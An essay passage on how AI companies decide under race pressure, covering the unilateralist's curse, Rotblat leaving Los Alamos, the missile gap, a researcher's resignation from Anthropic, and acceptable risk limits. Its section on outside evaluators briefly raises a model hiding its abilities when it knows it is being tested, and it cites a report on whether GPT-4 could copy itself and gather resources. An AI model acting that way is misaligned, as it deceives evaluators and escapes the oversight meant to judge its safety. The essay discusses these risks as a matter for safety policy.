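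Exceptions would be worthwhile only if the benefit of each good case were more than 3.8 times the harm of each bad one. Large stakes don't guarantee that, because in an AI race they increase the harm of being wrong along with the benefit of being right.

Yudkowsky justifies such rules by their consequences and doesn't think they are right in themselves. They are for people who know that their moment-to-moment judgement is unreliable, and an AI without this bias wouldn't need them. Philosophers often reply with a case in which killing one person is certain to save five. One could answer that no human can be that certain, but Yudkowsky considers this a dodge, since real institutions face such choices. For example, every legal system accepts that it will jail some innocent people in order to jail the guilty.

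The founding of the AI companies fits this account. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. The founders may have been right each time about the older company, but that wouldn't show that the new one deserved more trust. They were also judging companies that they would run themselves.

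### The most optimistic developer decides

People with no selfish bias can still make bad decisions as a group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing research that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Each wants what is best for all and acts only if the benefits seem larger than the harms. Because one person is enough to take the action, the result depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

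In one numerical example, an action has a true value of −1, so nobody should take it. Each person's estimate is the true value plus an independent random error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate comes out positive only if the error is above 1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of N people gets a positive estimate is 1 − 0.84ᴺ.

| People who could act | Chance that somebody wrongly does |
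|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

The remedy is to require more than a positive estimate before acting. Your decision matters only if everyone else has held back, which is evidence that you are too optimistic. For four people and a typical mix of good and bad actions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each person should act only if their estimate is above 1. By the same formula, this cuts the chance of a wrong action from 50 to 9 percent, and the group would still take an action with a true value of +1 about 94 percent of the time.

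A developer deciding whether to let AI systems improve themselves is in this position if its rivals have held back. Unlike the people in the model, real developers profit from going ahead, so their errors lean towards optimism. They also read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are partly shared. One developer is therefore less likely to reach a very different judgement from the rest, but comparing their judgements won't reveal a mistake that they all make.

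Refusing to join a joint effort can be an error of the same kind. If a pause is a good idea, worth +1, but works only if all four developers join, there is again a 50 percent chance that at least one wrongly refuses, so the pause could fail even if every developer were sincere. Bostrom and colleagues call this kind of error spoiling and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

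The remedy also discourages people who are right when everyone else is wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay in reply, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Their case is stronger for mistakes that nobody can undo.

### Maximising one thing

Holden Karnofsky's *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) warns effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible, that maximising is dangerous. Maximising something means giving up everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. Karnofsky thinks nobody can define or measure "the most good" well enough to be sure.

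Karnofsky gives promises as one example. Someone who maximises will keep a promise only if the calculation favours it, and people calculate differently. If 80 percent of a group concluded that honesty was best and 20 percent concluded that it wasn't, the group would become noticeably less trustworthy, and the honest majority would have less reason to stay honest. Karnofsky thought that effective altruists mostly avoided this problem because they were moderate people with mixed values. Two months after the essay appeared, FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent supporter of the movement, collapsed in a fraud. Karnofsky said he would now write that part of the essay less reassuringly.

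One reader objected that most pressures, including the wish to be liked and to live a normal life, push people towards moderation. Those pressures are probably weaker inside a company whose staff, investors and customers all want it to win. It is also likely to maximise its lead, since public rankings show who is ahead and nothing comparable shows who is safe. It could easily sacrifice its rivals' trust for that lead, and rivals need to trust each other to slow down together.

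### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could make a bomb of unprecedented power. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he told other scientists, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb too, and this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later joined the American project at Los Alamos.

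The German army had given up on an atomic bomb in 1942, but the Allies didn't know that. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission, Alsos, found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve. He explained in "Leaving the Bomb Project", a 1985 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that he no longer had a reason to be there.

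Rotblat's colleagues stayed. He recalled that many wanted to see whether their calculations were right, others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few worried about their careers. His superiors asked him not to discuss his reasons and said instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so the others never had to answer his objection. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July.

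Momentum explains only part of this. On 18 September 1944, two months before the discovery in Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note saying that the bomb might "perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", so the project already had a second purpose. But fear of Germany had persuaded Rotblat and many others to accept the work, and few of them seem to have reconsidered when that reason disappeared.

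A researcher who joined an AI company to beat a particular rival could make the same mistake. The parallel is closer for the contest with China, since analysts disagree about whether the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence at all. It is weaker for the race between American companies, whose rivals plainly exist.

Häggström also compares the Los Alamos physicists' report on whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The physicists ended theirs by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". OpenAI judged that GPT-4 probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Both projects went ahead, and neither disaster happened. The comparison is slightly unfair to the physicists, because their written report records their remaining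 doubts but dates from 1946, after the test, so officials can't have ignored it as a warning.

### A missile gap in the other direction

In November 1957, a month after Sputnik's launch, an expert committee led by H. Rowan Gaither warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might leave America's bombers almost defenceless by 1959. It recommended raising the planned number of American intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. In a secret estimate that December, intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

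A National Intelligence Estimate of 21 September 1961, which used photographs from the first spy satellites, put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25. Even this was too high, since there were only about four. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly for reasons unrelated to the missile gap.

The Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger missile force, tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Similarly, some of the companies that warn loudest about China sell AI to the American military. An error as large as the missile gap is less likely now because anybody can test the models that Chinese developers release, though it is harder to know what those developers are keeping private.

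Such an error could also be worse with AI. The surplus missiles of the 1960s were expensive and added to the danger of war, but governments could leave them in their silos. If advanced AI is dangerous to build, a country that raced against an imaginary Chinese project would face that danger even if it never used the system it built.

### A resignation at Anthropic

On the day of Bessent's remarks, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic. He had worked on the early stages of model training for three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake.

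His account of Anthropic's reasoning resembles the example of the leader and the month's delay. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as saying that people there understand the stakes well but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, though he said the risk from present models is low. He also said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The two men largely agreed about the stakes but disagreed about whether to stay. Hubinger's choice to stay makes sense if other companies would carry on regardless and Anthropic's work makes their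 systems safer. Coxon doubts that this justifies the risk.

Coxon's testimony has limits. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared what would happen as the pressure grew, and thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China was being used to justify speed. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that some AI enthusiasts consider his exit part of a plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. He says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked others for advice. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving before he had worked there for the required six months, but he kept valuable shares in OpenAI. He pledged the value of those shares to AI safety groups only after public ridicule.

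By November he was less sure of himself. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* quotes him telling an audience at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. The enormous stakes alone couldn't settle whether he should stay, since either staying or leaving could save lives.

### When the emergency is real

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers must never aim at civilians except in a "supreme emergency", when a community faces a danger that is both imminent and unusually horrifying. He thinks Britain met both conditions when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and could strike back only by bombing German cities. By his account, the emergency had passed long before the bombing reached its height, so most of it had no such excuse. He also holds that leaders who use the exception are still guilty of a wrong,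 even if they had to commit it.

A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be horrifying enough to qualify for Walzer's exception, but it is harder to show that one is imminent while American developers are months ahead. Walzer also allows the exception only to political communities, not to private individuals, who may not kill innocent people even to save themselves. A company that endangered the public to save it would be claiming a right that he allows only to nations, which is close to Coxon's complaint about a private company's Slack. An AI race might also put all of humanity at risk, which bombing cities did not.

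Refusing to act on large stakes is also risky. If British and American scientists had dismissed a German atomic bomb as speculation in 1941, they would have been betting that Hitler's physicists would fail. They would have been right, but nobody could have known that at the time. Ordinary procedures exist because they usually work, but they may be too slow for a new kind of danger. People who want a pause in AI development also appeal to enormous stakes when they ask patients to wait longer for new medicines, so rejecting all such arguments would mean rejecting theirs too.

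Both sides can still agree that someone who claims an emergency should be able to say what would end it. The British case for bombing and Rotblat's case for the atomic bomb both depended on facts that changed within a few years. In his remark, Bessent did not say what would end the emergency.

### Rules fixed in advance

A company can decide what it won't do before a crisis, when no particular advantage is tempting it. The decision then no longer depends on a leader's calculation of the stakes, but the rule can't protect against a leader who rewrites it. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause when it expected that keeping the promise would mean falling behind.

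Laws are harder for a company to rewrite. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) recommends that people defer to existing laws and customs whenever the curse would be prevented if everyone did so. Under its slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", a dissenter can go on arguing. When two studies raised fears about biological weapons in the early 2000s, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information, so no single editor had to decide alone.

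Almost any rule that puts one person in charge would remove the unilateralist's curse, even an arbitrary rule such as letting the tallest person decide, but that person's own biases would still affect the decision. Deferring to the law helps only where a law applies, and American law still sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI. Rules also can't account for emergencies that nobody foresaw when writing them.

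### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could estimate what the leader left out, the chance that the model has a dangerous flaw. They gain nothing if the company wins, but the company decides what they see, and they may come from the same small professional community. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, went to METR, whose staff now work inside Anthropic. He publicly warned that humanity "may not survive" the race, so a shared background needn't make an evaluator lenient, but it may make an evaluator likely to repeat some of the company's errors.

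Häggström thinks that the tests themselves have three faults:

- No finite number of tests can cover every situation that a model will meet.
- A model that knows it is being tested could hide its abilities, so the testers have to trust the thing they are testing.
- The testers have to run the model before they know whether it is safe to run.

Evaluators may find out how dangerous the company's own model is, but they can say little about how a rival government would use its victory, which the leader must also weigh.

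### A set level of acceptable risk

Häggström compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who asks a passenger whether he may jump an opening bridge, saving five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Almost any passenger would refuse, but the companies haven't even asked the 8 billion people they may be endangering. Häggström accepts that giving each of them a veto would stop most large projects, and calls instead for democratic consent through elections in which voters understand the issue.

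No risk can be zero. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that people name the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI, which he called the "Faust parameter". His own was 2 percent, because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to name his, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

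Setting a risk limit beforehand stops a leader from moving it each time the rival gets closer. It does nothing about biased estimates, since a leader who wants to go ahead can conclude that the risk is just under the limit. Häggström therefore wants developers to have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

Like the thresholds for ignoring small probabilities, the limit has to cover everything the developers do together. If companies accepted a 2 percent risk of extinction for each new model, and the risks were independent, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The total risk might be lower if an early success produced an AI that could protect people from later ones. Without that, keeping the total to 2 percent would limit each of the 35 releases to an average risk of about 0.06 percent, and the companies would have to agree on how to divide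 the total.
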